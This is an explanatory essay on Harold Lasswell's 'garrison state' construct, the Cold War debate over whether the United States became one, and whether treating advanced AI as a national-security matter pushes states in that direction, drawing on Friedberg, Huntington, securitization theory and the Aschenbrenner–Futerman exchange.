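# Harold Lasswell's garrison state and the national-security turn in AI policy

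## What did Lasswell mean by a garrison state?

The garrison state is a possible future in which soldiers govern a modern industrial society and organize all of it for war. The American political scientist Harold Lasswell (1902–1978) gave the idea its best-known form in *The Garrison State*, an essay in the January 1941 *American Journal of Sociology*. The most powerful people in such a state would be "specialists on violence", people skilled in using or threatening force, chiefly soldiers (he later added the police). They would displace the "specialists on bargaining", or business people. Scholars argued for decades over whether the Cold War had turned the United States into something of the kind. The same debate now applies to advanced artificial intelligence, which governments treat as a matter of national security.

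Lasswell came to the subject from propaganda and psychiatry. According to Almond (1987), in *Harold Dwight Lasswell*, he wrote his doctoral dissertation on propaganda in the First World War, underwent psychoanalysis in Berlin with a student of Freud, and in the 1930s defined politics as the study of who gets what, when and how. In 1938 he left the University of Chicago for Washington, where he was soon advising government departments on the analysis of wartime propaganda. This background helps explain why the essay is more about morale, guilt and public relations than about armies.

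Lasswell had already used the phrase in a seven-page article called "Sino-Japanese Crisis: The Garrison State versus the Civilian State". He published it in 1937, the year Japan began its full-scale invasion of China and bombed Shanghai and Nanjing from the air. The title presents the two kinds of state as opposites, as does the publisher's description of a later collection of his essays on the theme. Lasswell regarded the article as a preliminary discussion.

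### The developmental construct

Lasswell called his picture of the garrison state a "developmental construct", by which he meant a "total" picture of how a whole society might be arranged. To form one, a scholar studies trend curves, correlations and experiments, then imagines the future society by drawing on everything else he has read and lived through. Lasswell contrasted this with the common "itemistic" method, which takes a few measurable items, such as population or output, and extends each curve by a stated rule. A scholar could not tell from twenty years of rising military spending, for example, who would govern at the end of them. Lasswell admitted that his own method was imaginative, but argued that a sensible person would not discard experience just because it had not been codified.

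The purpose was to help scholars decide what to study first. Anthropologists who saw "primitive" societies disappearing had good reason to record them promptly. By the same logic, a social scientist who values democracy, and who thinks it may be in danger, has reason to begin with whatever bears on its survival. (Lasswell did not think science could supply the value. That came from upbringing and culture.)

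People who act rationally compare several versions of the future, but they tend to leave their expectations as hunches. Lasswell asked his readers to compare the garrison state with rival constructs and assign a probability to each. He called the probability of a future event "subjective" and reserved "objective probability" for propositions about the past. He conceded that the garrison state might be less probable than some of its rivals, and he did not assign it a probability himself.

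Lasswell denied that he was making a forecast, and his later work suggests a reason beyond caution. Brunner, in the encyclopedia entry *Lasswell, Harold D.*, cites his 1951 view that the scientific study of human relations contributes more through insight than through prediction. People who become aware of what is driving them can choose differently, and then the old regularity no longer holds. A successful warning about the garrison state would therefore help prevent the outcome it described. The blog post *substantive #1* (2008) adds that the construct depends on both observation of real possibilities and the values of an audience of democratic citizens, and that it would cease to alarm if either were missing. The post also raises the question of whether Lasswell should simply have written a novel.

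Lasswell's wording becomes less modest as his description proceeds, with the "may" of the opening pages turning into "will", and in places into "we may be sure" and "most assuredly". The details are still no more certain than the construct as a whole, which matters to anyone using it as a test.

### A military state with modern technology

Lasswell pointed out that rule by soldiers was not new. Auguste Comte had described history as a passage from military through feudal to industrial society, and Herbert Spencer had divided societies into a military type based on force and an industrial type based on contract. Lasswell asked whether the military state, which Comte had placed first, could return after the industrial stage, equipped with the inventions of industrial society.

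Lasswell thought that no garrison state yet existed, and he excluded two kinds of government that came close. The great powers had given their armed forces enormous authority in emergencies, but those grants lacked the relative permanence and the public acceptance that "complete the garrison state". A wartime government can therefore censor, conscript and requisition on a vast scale and still fall outside the definition, if people expect the arrangement to end with the war. Military dictatorships in less industrial countries had some permanence, but they only borrowed pieces of modern technology and did not govern a society built on it.

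Lasswell placed some transitional forms between the business-dominated state and the garrison state. In the "party propaganda state" the propagandist dominates, while in the "party bureaucratic state" the party's organization men make the vital decisions. He also allowed for mixtures, in which those who monopolize the party share power with those who monopolize the market. He asked which country might become a garrison state first and listed Japan, Germany, Russia and the United States as candidates, but he did not answer the question.

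### From air war to the soldier-manager

Lasswell's explanation of how a garrison state develops starts with the bomber. In earlier wars, soldiers took the physical risk while the people at home supplied them from safety. Air war removed much of that difference, and Lasswell noted that civilian casualties might at times exceed military ones. He called this spread of risk to the whole population the "socialization of danger". Where the danger is permanent, he argued, the nation becomes "one unified technical enterprise", because housing, transport, food and factory discipline all affect whether the country can fight. Those who direct the violence must therefore concern themselves with the entire life of the community.

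Hans Speier, a sociologist whose articles Lasswell recommended to his readers, had described the industrial side of this two years earlier in *Class Structure and "Total War"* (Speier, 1939). He wrote that modern armies depend on an immense labour force. In the First World War, the United States had needed seventeen people working at home to equip each soldier it sent overseas. The most careful estimate Speier could find for a future war was nine to twelve and a half, depending on the type of fighting. A French army corps consumed 120 tons of supplies a day at the start of the First World War, and by the end a single division needed 200. Commanders of such forces also had to take an interest in railways, machine shops and the supply of mechanics.

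In the fighting society, Lasswell wrote, "all social change is translated into battle potential". In a garrison state, a new school or a wage rise is valued for what it adds to fighting effectiveness, rather than to profit as in a business society. To judge this, officers have to understand how modern production runs, both technically and psychologically. They therefore have to learn to supervise technical operations, administer large organizations, handle personnel and deal with the public. Lasswell called it a seeming paradox that, as states become more militarized, their specialists on violence spend more time on the skills of nonviolence.

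Propaganda was especially important among those skills. An assembly line is easy to sabotage, so workers have to feel they have some part in the common effort. Modern technology makes that feeling hard to produce because it splits people among thousands of specialized occupations, each with its own experience, outlook and loyalties. Lasswell concluded that concerted action in such a society depends on guiding people's minds, and that military rulers would have to become good at it.

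Lasswell attributed the decline of business elites to their failure to manage the productive power in their hands, a separate explanation that most short accounts of the essay omit. In his view, they had let the economy swing between wild expansion and idle factories, and had refused the reforms that steady investment required. Where they kept refusing, the business state had already begun to disintegrate. He expected that soldiers would not feel bound by the conventions that business elites followed.

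The early links in this chain hold up well, but Britain's experience casts doubt on the later ones. Garon (2023), in *Defending Civilians against Aerial Bombardment*, compares the home fronts of Japan, Germany and Britain and finds that, in the countries under bombing, civil defence did more to mobilize daily life than any other wartime imperative. Yet Britain went through the socialization of danger and still voted its wartime prime minister out of office in July 1945. Speier also warned against inferring social consequences directly from a technology. He noted that individualistic customs kept the government in the American Civil War from using the existing railways as efficiently as it could have.

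The last step in Lasswell's argument is the weakest. He explained convincingly why soldiers who ruled an industrial society would need the skills of managers, but he said much less about how they would come to rule it. Total war requires planning on a huge scale, but civilians can do that planning. Lasswell left open even whether the transition would involve a violent revolution.

### Life under the specialists on violence

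Lasswell expected the rulers of the garrison state to abolish unemployment "psychologically", mainly by redefining it, because the word "unemployed" implies that millions of people are superfluous. In exchange, everyone must work. All work is public work, refusing it is a breach of military discipline, and those who will not fit in must obey or die. The labour gangs in prisons and concentration camps also serve as a spectacle, whose effect Lasswell explained by drawing on his psychoanalytic training. He argued that people brought up from childhood to suppress any impulse to defy authority feel uneasy at the sight of the gangs, and relieve the unease by immediately deciding that the prisoners must be guilty.

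In Lasswell's garrison state, democratic institutions disappear, though their vocabulary may survive. Because elections let people form and express opinions, the rulers replace them with plebiscites, which permit only unanimous demonstrations. Only one party is legal, or there are no parties. Legislatures disappear, and any large consultative body that remains meets very briefly each year to hear ceremonial speeches and ratify what the leadership has decided, so petitions become more important. The supreme authority and his council make the law, and the ruling group fills its own vacancies, mostly from the officer corps. A garrison state could suspend what Lasswell called "instrumental" democracy, in which many people actually share authority and control, while celebrating "mystic" democracy, in which a few people hold both and speak in the name of everyone.

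In a garrison state, economic, religious and cultural bodies all become government agencies, and secret societies are the only independent associations left.

Lasswell used four values to describe who gets what: power, respect, income and safety. Power meant a share in important decisions, those a community enforces with its most severe penalties. He measured respect by "reciprocal intimacy", roughly the degree to which people treat one another as equals. In a garrison state, safety would be the most evenly distributed value, since bombs fall on all classes, and power the least. Income and respect would lie in between, with extremes of wealth reduced to maintain morale and a marked concentration of people in the middle and upper-middle strata. The forced labourers would be at the bottom and tend to become a permanent "pariah caste".

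Speier agreed that total war narrows the differences in safety between parts of the population, but his own figures show that exemption from military service varied widely by occupation. In Austria-Hungary in 1917, about 82 of every 100 male railway workers were exempt, against fewer than 3 of every 100 in agriculture (not counting furloughs for the harvest). Bombing makes the risks to soldiers and civilians more equal, but conscription still distributes risk by occupation because an industrial war economy exempts workers it cannot replace.

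Lasswell observed that machines were reducing the need for unskilled workers. As their labour lost value in production, he thought, it would lose value in war as well, so the rulers would treat them with less consideration, except when the state needed them as fighters and had to flatter them. They would be the main targets of forced labour, together with suspected members of any rival elite. He also thought that advances in pharmacology might one day let rulers use drugs instead of propaganda to deaden the critical faculties of people they held in low esteem. Speier's evidence supports the part about skill, since in October 1937 almost every British aircraft manufacturer was waiting for the labour exchanges to find it skilled metalworkers. But Speier also expected war to produce a general shortage of labour, which would give even unskilled workers some value.

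### Production, ceremony and the engineers

The garrison state can keep its factories running steadily, and modern industry could supply civilians with far more than they have. But a comfortable population might become less willing to make sacrifices. Lasswell therefore expected the elite to hold back civilian consumption, produce weapons in which it took a professional interest, and regard any rise in consumer goods as a sign of growing "frivolousness". War scares would keep people willing to go without. If the scares never led to violence, however, they would lose their effect, and the rulers would feel that some bloodletting was necessary.

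Lasswell also described a pull in the opposite direction, away from war. Soldiers control fear through drill and repetition, and a state preoccupied with danger would adopt more and more ritual, until ceremony became an unacknowledged substitute for fighting. The elite would have a material reason to prefer ceremony, since a real war might force them to give up some of their high incomes to preserve morale. Lasswell expected opposition from ambitious junior officers and, at times, murmurs of discontent among the wider public. He did not say which side would prevail. Because his construct allows for both a garrison state that fights regularly and one that only parades for decades, frequent war is a poor test of whether a country has become one.

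Lasswell thought his garrison state would be far less rigid than the military states of antiquity, because any modern technical society contains many scientists and engineers who spend their days looking for new ways to use nature. They can demonstrate by fairly impersonal methods that a proposal improves fighting effectiveness, and rulers who care about it have to listen. This gives them influence over the state's methods, but Lasswell did not suggest that they would have any say over what those methods were used for.

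Lasswell ended with questions for the "friend of democracy", who should try to defer the garrison state and, if it proved unavoidable, save what he could inside it. One question was whether "civilianizing" the ruling elite would reduce the harm to people. Lasswell wanted research on this, including case studies of successful and unsuccessful attempts to civilianize specialists on violence. The answer isn't obvious from his own account, in which officers already have the skills of civilian managers and rule more efficiently because of them. For civilianizing to make their rule milder as well, the officers would need more than those skills, such as a habit of judging policies by some measure other than battle potential.

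### How to recognize one

Lasswell drew up no checklist, but his description contains the material for one.

- Specialists on violence take the most important decisions and choose their own successors. Influence over civilian rulers is not enough.
- Their rule is lasting, and the population accepts it as the normal order. Emergency powers that lapse do not count.
- Plebiscites have replaced contested elections, the legislature has gone or merely ratifies, and no lawful association exists outside government.
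- Everyone has a duty to work for the state, which enforces it with labour gangs and, in the last resort, death.
- Incomes bunch in the middle and upper-middle ranges, above a caste of forced labourers.
- Production runs at a steady rate and serves fighting effectiveness first, while the rulers deliberately limit what civilians can consume.

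## Did the Cold War turn the United States into a garrison state?

Americans argued about whether wars abroad would regiment life at home well before Lasswell wrote his essay. Opponents of intervention in Europe and Asia said that joining great-power wars would turn the country into an armed camp. Michael Lind's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* (The National Interest, 2021) shows that supporters of intervention raised the same fear about staying out. Woodrow Wilson told an audience in St. Louis in 1919 that without the League of Nations the country would need a great standing army, with every man trained to arms, and that a nation under military orders could not be free. Two decades later Lewis Douglas, Franklin Roosevelt's former budget director, said that retreating to the "cyclone cellar" while Germany won in Europe would mean a totalitarian state at home. In 1950 the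 Truman administration carried the argument into the Cold War with NSC-68, its strategy paper for containing the Soviet Union. NSC-68 warned that if Soviet power kept growing, some Americans would accept peace on Soviet terms and many others would try to defend the country through a "regimented system".

Both camps accepted that lasting danger militarizes a society, but they disagreed about which foreign policy would make the danger last. Nobody can settle that disagreement from the historical record, because the United States did intervene and the isolated America that Wilson and Douglas described never came about.

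Lind sorts regimes by whether they keep their national independence and civil liberty. A democratic republic keeps both. A garrison state gives up liberty to save independence, and a "tributary state" does the reverse. A "castle society" has neither, because its government is too weak to protect anyone and those who can afford it hire private guards. In Lind's account, Wilson, Roosevelt and their successors accepted some years of limited militarization so that the country would never have to choose between liberty and independence. Lind's definition of a garrison state is looser than Lasswell's. It depends on lost liberty and not on who governs, so a besieged country under a civilian dictator would qualify. Much of the later disagreement about the Cold War comes from similar changes of definition.

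### Lasswell's revision

The Cold War United States was not a garrison state by the standard of Lasswell's 1941 essay, because parties competed, Congress legislated, and presidents left office when they lost. But Lasswell had changed his description of the garrison state by then.

Lasswell returned to the subject in *National Security and Individual Freedom* (1950), a study for the Committee for Economic Development, a policy group of business leaders. Around the same time he began to write of a "garrison-prison state", in which police rise alongside soldiers. He now described a gradual process in which soldiers and police begin as advisers to civilian officials and gain stature as the crisis continues, even in countries with strong traditions of civilian supremacy. He published "The Garrison-State Hypothesis Today" in 1962. Fitch (1985), in *The Garrison State in America*, summarizes Lasswell's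 revised position that the modern garrison state would keep many of the external forms of democracy while effective power passed to an elite of military officers and "militarized civilians". These civilians are office-holders or managers who may never have worn a uniform but who think and decide in terms of fighting effectiveness.

This fixes the weakest part of the original argument, its explanation of how soldiers gain power. Soldiers no longer need to take over, because enough civilians come to think as they do.

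The revision makes the claim harder to test. A contested election was evidence against the 1941 version, but it counts for little against the later one, since elections are among the forms that may survive. Lasswell had earlier disclaimed any forecast, but he now presented the hypothesis as what he expected to happen in world politics.

At a 1986 symposium on the garrison state, the political scientist Yehezkel Dror made two claims that are hard to reconcile. According to Nechemias, in *Lasswell Panelists Consider Integrity of Democracies When Defense Dominates*, Dror said that such constructs are building blocks for thinking, which scholars should distinguish from concepts made for empirical testing. He also said that world history since the First World War refutes Lasswell, because no democratic society had been transformed under war-like tension. The second claim counts against the 1941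 version, but Dror conceded that a class of experts in violence had gained considerable power over intelligence, defence and crisis management, which fits the revised version quite well. He regarded this as tolerable, arguing that democracies are mixed regimes that already rely on undemocratic institutions such as the Supreme Court.

Testing the revised version requires a way to observe effective power. Desch (1999), in *Civilian Control of the Military*, proposes finding issues on which civilian leaders and officers disagree and seeing who prevails. This works for ordinary civil-military disputes, but it would fail if the civilians were themselves militarized. Officials who already share the generals' preferences have no disputes with them, so a scholar counting disputes would record firm civilian control.

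Counting veterans in office does not solve the problem either. In *Good for the Military*, Fust (2019) found six veterans in the first Trump administration's cabinet and cited an insider's estimate that active and retired military people made up around 30% of its National Security Council, while the number of veterans in Congress had been falling since the mid-1970s. Fust concluded that the country did not meet Lasswell's criteria. But a military career is weak evidence of a militarized outlook. Eisenhower, a former Supreme Allied Commander, repeatedly cut the armed forces' requests for new weapons when he was president. A better test would be what civilians decide when fighting effectiveness conflicts with solvency, liberty or welfare.

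### Huntington and Eisenhower

Samuel Huntington, who edited the volume containing Lasswell's 1962 essay, had earlier seen a nearly opposite danger. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms*, he argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that three things shaped American civil-military relations: the external threat, the constitutional structure, and a dominant liberal, antimilitary ideology. Kaplan, in *Looking the World in the Eye*, reads the book as a warning that this liberal society needed a professional military committed to conservative realism to protect it. On this reading, civilians who did not understand force were a greater danger to the country than its professional officers.

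Huntington's remedy was "objective control", in which civilians leave officers wide autonomy within their technical field and receive complete political obedience in return. Under "subjective control", civilians supervise the military at every level and try to make it resemble civilian society. Lasswell had wanted scholars to study "civilianizing" the specialists on violence. Huntington's reasoning suggests that this would not make them less harmful, because an officer who learns to manage factories and public opinion is leaving his profession, and Huntington relied on professionalism to keep officers obedient.

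Atkinson (2023) points out that Huntington begins his book by asking officers to obey any legitimate civilian regime but ends it by promising security, and even redemption, if the nations of the world adopt core military values. His plan to "militarize the military" has become a plan to "militarize the civilian", which is much the same thing Lasswell feared.

Desch attacks Lasswell's premise more directly, arguing that civilians find it easiest to control the military when the main threats are external and hardest when they are internal. He writes that the United States and the Soviet Union were both models of military subordination during the Cold War, and that civilian control weakened in both after it ended, though neither faced much danger of a coup. His argument is a serious objection to the 1941 essay but not to the revised version, since militarized civilians could fully control their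 generals and still run the country for war.

In his farewell address of January 17, 1961, President Eisenhower warned against "unwarranted influence" by the "military-industrial complex", the combination of an immense military establishment and a large arms industry, which he called new in American experience. Lasswell expected soldiers to displace business people, whereas Eisenhower worried that soldiers and arms manufacturers would gain influence together inside an elected government. He still thought the country needed both. Lind stresses that earlier in the speech Eisenhower said the Soviet threat had compelled the country to create a permanent arms industry. *Liking Ike*, in The National Interest, observes that Eisenhower had also built much of the national-security apparatus himself.

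### Friedberg's contract state

The political scientist Aaron Friedberg gave the fullest argument that the United States did not become a garrison state. *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg 2000) starts from Charles Tilly's thesis that war made the modern state, because rulers who needed armies had to build tax systems and bureaucracies to support them. Distance from Europe had spared the United States this pressure for a century and a half. The pressure arrived after 1945, but the country already had a political tradition that the founders had built partly in reaction against strong European states.

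Friedberg studies five ways the government turned the country's resources into military power between 1945 and about 1961. Two extracted money and manpower, and the other three directed resources into arms production, military research and the industries that supported defence. For each, he asks which alternatives had serious backing and a real chance of adoption. He finds that in every case the main alternatives would have required more effort from society and a more intrusive central state.

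Conscription shows the pattern best. Advocates of universal military training wanted to train all young men, but Congress never put the scheme into effect. The government kept a selective draft, which became a light burden in peacetime. In *Fortress America*, his Washington Examiner review of the book, Victor Davis Hanson reports that the share of eligible young men drafted fell from 6% in 1953 to less than 0.5% by 1960. Some of that fall reflects the end of the Korean War in 1953. Still, drafting fewer than one eligible man in two hundred is far from Lasswell's universal duty to work for the state. The draft ended on June 30, 1973, while the Cold War was still going on.

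The other mechanisms developed similarly. Defence spending stayed below 10% of gross national product through the 1950s and 1960s, apart from spikes during the Korean War, the Sputnik crisis and Vietnam. Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy all cut military requests, often against fierce opposition in Congress. Local resistance defeated plans to scatter factories so that bombing could not destroy them together. The government bought more of its weapons from private suppliers than ever before, and navy yards gradually lost their dominance in shipbuilding. Universities and private laboratories competed for research money. *Lecture 2* (Petersen, 2003) summarizes an earlier article by Friedberg as concluding that the United States became a "contract state" instead of a garrison state.

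Friedberg attributes this restraint mainly to institutions and ideas, and less to interests. The separation of powers made centralization harder. Groups with selfish reasons to oppose a programme gained strength by calling it statist, whether or not the label was fair. Many senior officials also believed in limiting the state, which Friedberg finds remarkable because national leaders elsewhere have usually been among the keenest state-builders. He acknowledges that some southern Democrats defended states' rights because they were racists. He also thinks the results might have been catastrophic for the United States and its allies if the most determined anti-statists had won.

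The main rival to Friedberg's explanation is nuclear technology. Stephen Krasner had argued that nuclear weapons allowed even a weak government to field the world's most formidable force. Friedberg replies that the weapons did not dictate a strategy, since the Soviet Union had them too and prepared for a long, all-out war. American planners also had plausible alternatives that would have needed far more men and factories. This shows that the United States had a choice, but not that anti-statist feeling would have been enough to prevent a garrison state without a relatively cheap way to deter attack. According to the CIA's *Review The Age of Eisenhower*, Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons because he recognized that the country could not match the Soviet Union in manpower or weapon for weapon, and wanted a manageable budget. Geography also helped. Petersen's notes raise the question of whether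 the United States would have stayed the same if the Soviet Union had been where Canada is.

Friedberg also claims that restraint helped the United States compete by protecting its economy, its technological energy and public support for a long contest. He is more careful about the effect on Moscow, writing that there is some evidence that Soviet planners moved scarce scientists and engineers into military work in the 1960s and 1970s to keep pace, which slowed their economy further. But he thought a final judgment depended on how Soviet leaders saw matters, and he did not think anyone had yet established that. He allows that a much smaller American force might have deterred them.

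Friedberg measures how much the state takes and directs, while Lasswell cared most about who decides. In Petersen's summary of Friedberg's article, the Soviet Union was the real garrison state, draining its economy and society for war. But the Communist Party governed it, and Desch treats its officers as a model of subordination, so on Lasswell's terms it looks more like his "party bureaucratic state". Conversely, a country could tax lightly and end conscription but still leave its important decisions to people who judge everything by its military value.

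According to Desch, Huntington thought the separation of powers lets officers play one branch of government off against another and win more autonomy. The arrangement that Friedberg credits with keeping the state small may therefore have made the military harder to control. Friedberg's strongest evidence that civilians made the decisions is the record of presidents refusing military requests. Even that evidence is mixed, because the fierce opposition to those refusals came from elected members of Congress, who could themselves have been militarized civilians.

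The contract state has a similar weakness. Hanson notes that critics might question how private a firm is when it depends on federal research contracts and employs former officers as salesmen. The United States avoided one kind of concentrated power by keeping production out of government arsenals, but this also strengthened the arms industry that Eisenhower warned about.

Even the end of the draft has drawn complaints. In *At the Court of Chaos*, his 2006 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, Katznelson noted that the United States then spent about 3% of its GDP on a volunteer force of 1.4 million, compared with 16 million under arms in the Second World War, when the population was half as large. He shared the historian David Kennedy's worry that a force requiring so little of citizens makes military adventures a constant temptation. Dror had gone further in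 1986, recommending universal military service on the Swiss or Israeli model to protect against the garrison state. He wanted to prevent a gulf between those who defend a country and those who only pay for its defense. Friedberg, by contrast, counts the defeat of universal training as one of the ways the United States avoided becoming a garrison state.

### Hogan and the price of security

Michael Hogan's *A Cross of Iron* studies many of the same struggles over budgets, manpower and science between 1945 and 1954, but reaches a gloomier conclusion. Hogan describes a contest over the nation's political identity, in which Truman and Eisenhower tried to reconcile older American values with a new ideology of national security. In a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, he says the balance they struck left Americans with less federal money for housing and education, military influence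 in civilian affairs, an "increasingly imperial presidency", unwelcome taxes and persistent deficits. The reviewer cites Hogan as an example of the academic view that the United States did create a garrison state. The passage hardly supports that, since Hogan also thinks the outcome could have been much worse.

Friedberg and Hogan both say that the state grew and that a tradition hostile to state power limited its growth. Friedberg calls the garrison-state account "incomplete and disproportionate" rather than simply wrong. He compares the result with the stronger state that influential people thought necessary for survival, and is impressed by how little the country gave up, while Hogan focuses on what it did give up. More budget figures would not settle their disagreement, because a tax rate can be lower than the Pentagon's supporters wanted and still higher than most voters liked.

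Two of their differences are partly factual. Hogan says defence crowded out social spending, whereas Hanson, drawing on Friedberg, says domestic spending far outpaced military spending between 1945 and 1990. Both can be true, because Hogan's period ends in 1954 and domestic programmes grew enormously in the 1960s. The other difference concerns military influence in civilian life. Friedberg offers little reply on this, and says in his introduction that he will not assess what mobilization did to American politics, law, education or culture. Lasswell's revised version would have to be tested on those effects, so Friedberg's evidence defeats the idea of a fully mobilized America much more decisively than that of a militarized elite.

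The standard also depended on the observer's politics. The Claremont reviewer notes that conservatives feared military spending would bring economic controls and break limited government, while liberals feared McCarthyism and the neglect of schools. An American who lost a job in a loyalty investigation could reasonably consider Friedberg's comparison with the Soviet Union irrelevant, though such persecution does not by itself put specialists on violence in power.

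### Fitch's count of threats

The political scientist J. Samuel Fitch tried to test the revised hypothesis during the Cold War. He assumed that a garrison state can emerge only if people strongly expect violence and have a clear enemy in mind, but that these conditions alone would not produce one. He analysed the content of State of the Union messages since 1946 and public opinion surveys. He concluded that the United States had been in a new cold war since 1977, citing a strong sense of threat, frequent references to aggression and conflict, and a heavy emphasis on the Soviet Union as the enemy.

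That dating puts the start of the change in Jimmy Carter's first year, four years before Ronald Reagan took office. Fitch thought the new period might be more dangerous than the old one. After Vietnam, Americans no longer agreed about foreign policy, so he expected worse friction between civilians and the military, and possibly a greater danger that someone would try to institute "some form of garrison state".

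If fear of war had disappeared from speeches and surveys, Fitch's assumption would have ruled out a garrison state for the time being, but finding plenty of fear shows only that one could develop. A president may also exaggerate a threat in a State of the Union message to get a budget through Congress, or play one down to calm voters. Fitch's method does not measure who held power, the part of Lasswell's revised claim that most needed evidence.

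## Does treating AI as a national-security matter push a state in that direction?

Few writers on AI use the term "garrison state", and none appears to have applied Lasswell's construct by name to the most capable AI systems. Evangelista and Crawford (2025) come closest in *How Has War Shaped American Democracy?* They quote Lasswell's 1941 essay at length and ask what the wars after September 11, 2001 did to American institutions, but they mention AI only in passing. They cite the legal scholar Harold Koh, who served in the Obama administration and recalls that it usually fought with special operations, AI and cyberweapons, tools a president can use with almost no congressional oversight.

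A 2025 article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, says the "garrison state" has arrived and discusses AI-weapons companies such as Anduril and Palantir. But it credits the warning to Eisenhower and mainly criticizes contractors, who received 54% of the Pentagon's discretionary spending from 2020 to 2024. Lasswell expected soldiers to push business people aside, so rich contractors are poor evidence for his version of the garrison state.

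Davutoğlu makes a similar argument in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, without invoking Lasswell. She argues that the United States increasingly treats its AI companies' products as part of the state's capability, though it has not nationalized the companies. She expects this to bring executive coordination, classified evaluations and less transparency.

### From fear to exceptional power

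Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, addresses how people who expect violence come to accept that someone should have extraordinary powers, a step that Lasswell did not fully explain.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) summarizes the theory as follows. A speaker with some authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, traditionally the nation, and calls for urgent measures that break the normal rules. If the audience accepts the claim, those measures become legitimate and the issue is "securitized"; otherwise, the speaker has only attempted to securitize it.

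The theory does not require the danger to be real, or the largest one around. Gideon Futerman, a researcher at Oxford, gives the example of a coal power station near a border that kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country through air pollution. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb it. If a missile from the same country killed five people, bombing the launch site would become a live option. (A missile also shows hostile intent, so the difference is not only in how people talk. Futerman grants that material facts make some issues easier to securitize than others.)

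The audience is the useful part for Lasswell's argument. Expecting violence does not transfer power to anyone until somebody uses that expectation to ask for power, and the audience can refuse, as Congress did when it declined to put universal military training into effect.

However, the theory does not settle who receives the power. In the COVID-19 pandemic, governments confined people to their homes in response to a threat that had nothing to do with soldiers. The theory also does not settle how long the power lasts, whereas Lasswell's garrison state had to be relatively permanent. The wars after 2001 suggest that an exceptional measure can last for decades without anyone arguing that it should. Evangelista and Crawford cite the economist Linda Bilmes, who found that four successive administrations used "emergency" budgets for war spending that was not urgent, which maintained the illusion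 that the funding was temporary. The Supreme Court ruled against the executive on the rights of detainees between 2004 and 2008, but has since become much more deferential.

### Threats and risks

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how Americans talk about AI as a security issue. They collected 25 "speech acts", including official documents, statements by scientific groups, Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on superintelligence, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with 30 codes and counted how often the codes appeared together.

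They distinguish threat language from risk language. In threat language, a speaker names an adversary, stresses urgency and justifies secrecy and unconstrained action. In risk language, a speaker describes conditions that might lead to harm and asks for precautions, such as monitoring and safety margins. Both differ from ordinary politics, where people trade one good against another. Government speakers used both kinds of language. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mostly in risk language, while a 2024 State Department statement contained neither. Scientific and technical groups more often presented AI as a danger to all humanity, which scholars call "macrosecuritization".

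The counts support the distinction. "Risk" appeared with "regulation" 66 times, compared with 7 times for "threat". Part of that gap exists because "risk" was the more common code, with 1,135 passages against 383. But relative to how often each code was used, "risk" still appeared with "regulation" about three times as often as "threat" did, and "adversary" appeared with "militarization" about three times as often as "risk" did.

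This evidence covers only vocabulary in a small sample, mostly from before Donald Trump's second term. It cannot show whether audiences accepted what they heard, and talk leads to power only when they do. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend risk management because they think it produces more durable and cooperative policy. That is plausible, but the coding does not test it.

Threat language does not always lead to more state control. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) documents how politicians and companies use the race with China to argue for removing rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state-level AI regulation. Supporters warned that the country would lose the race without it, but it did not become law. Deregulating companies is hard to reconcile with a garrison state in which the government takes them over. Lasswell's later version fits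 Abiri's evidence better, since a militarized civilian might well scrap a safety rule that slowed down a weapon.

### Aschenbrenner and Futerman

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the most discussed cases for treating AI as a matter of national survival. He was writing about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would grow frightened and ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AI, and that the national security state would then get "very heavily involved".

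Aschenbrenner welcomed this. He thought a state even months behind might never catch up, and that any treaty would be unstable because each side could easily break out of it. He feared most that China or another adversary would steal the key models just before progress accelerated. If Americans held such power, he hoped to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" to keep radically different values alive. He said he believed in democracy because he did not know which values were right.

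Futerman replied that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to describe. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and 6 of "humanity". Of the 7 uses of "existential", only 1 clearly referred to the danger from AI itself, and 3 referred to an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner treated the United States as the thing to protect and China as the threat.

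Futerman took his main evidence from the doctoral thesis of the political scientist Nathan Sears (2023), who examined ten attempts to get states to act on dangers to all humanity. These dangers included atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. In Futerman's summary, the attempts failed where great powers came to see the issue as a matter of national survival. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on international control of atomic energy after 1945 because each feared losing an arms race more than the bomb itself. States did better on the ozone hole and, to a degree, on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons.

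The pattern is suggestive, but it does not show that the framing caused the failures. The ozone layer had no military use, so governments had little reason to treat it as a contest. Governments might have raced for atomic bombs under any framing, because the bombs were militarily useful. Biological weapons are a better test because they have some military value, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them and then ran a large secret programme. Sears also defines failure partly as states not responding adequately to a danger to humanity, which makes it somewhat easier to find a link between failure and national rivalry.

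Critics made the same point about incentives, objecting that Futerman treated a choice between strategies as a choice between stories. If cooperation is unstable, they argued, changing the story will not stabilize it. They added that cooperation has its own risks, such as proliferation or a lasting authoritarian regime, and that Futerman had to show that national securitization was worse on balance.

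Futerman conceded that he had missed the passage in which Aschenbrenner considers a treaty, but replied that a treaty was never the only alternative. He argued that governments could handle AI through ordinary politics or risk management, and that Aschenbrenner had not shown that these would fail. He also doubted that the American security establishment had much of a record of preserving plurality. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* makes a narrower objection. It accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about spending, capabilities and military importance as believable, but denies that a government project must follow from them.

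Game theory suggests how both sides could be partly right. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) models the race as a "trust dilemma". In its example, two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would do better by racing whatever the other did.

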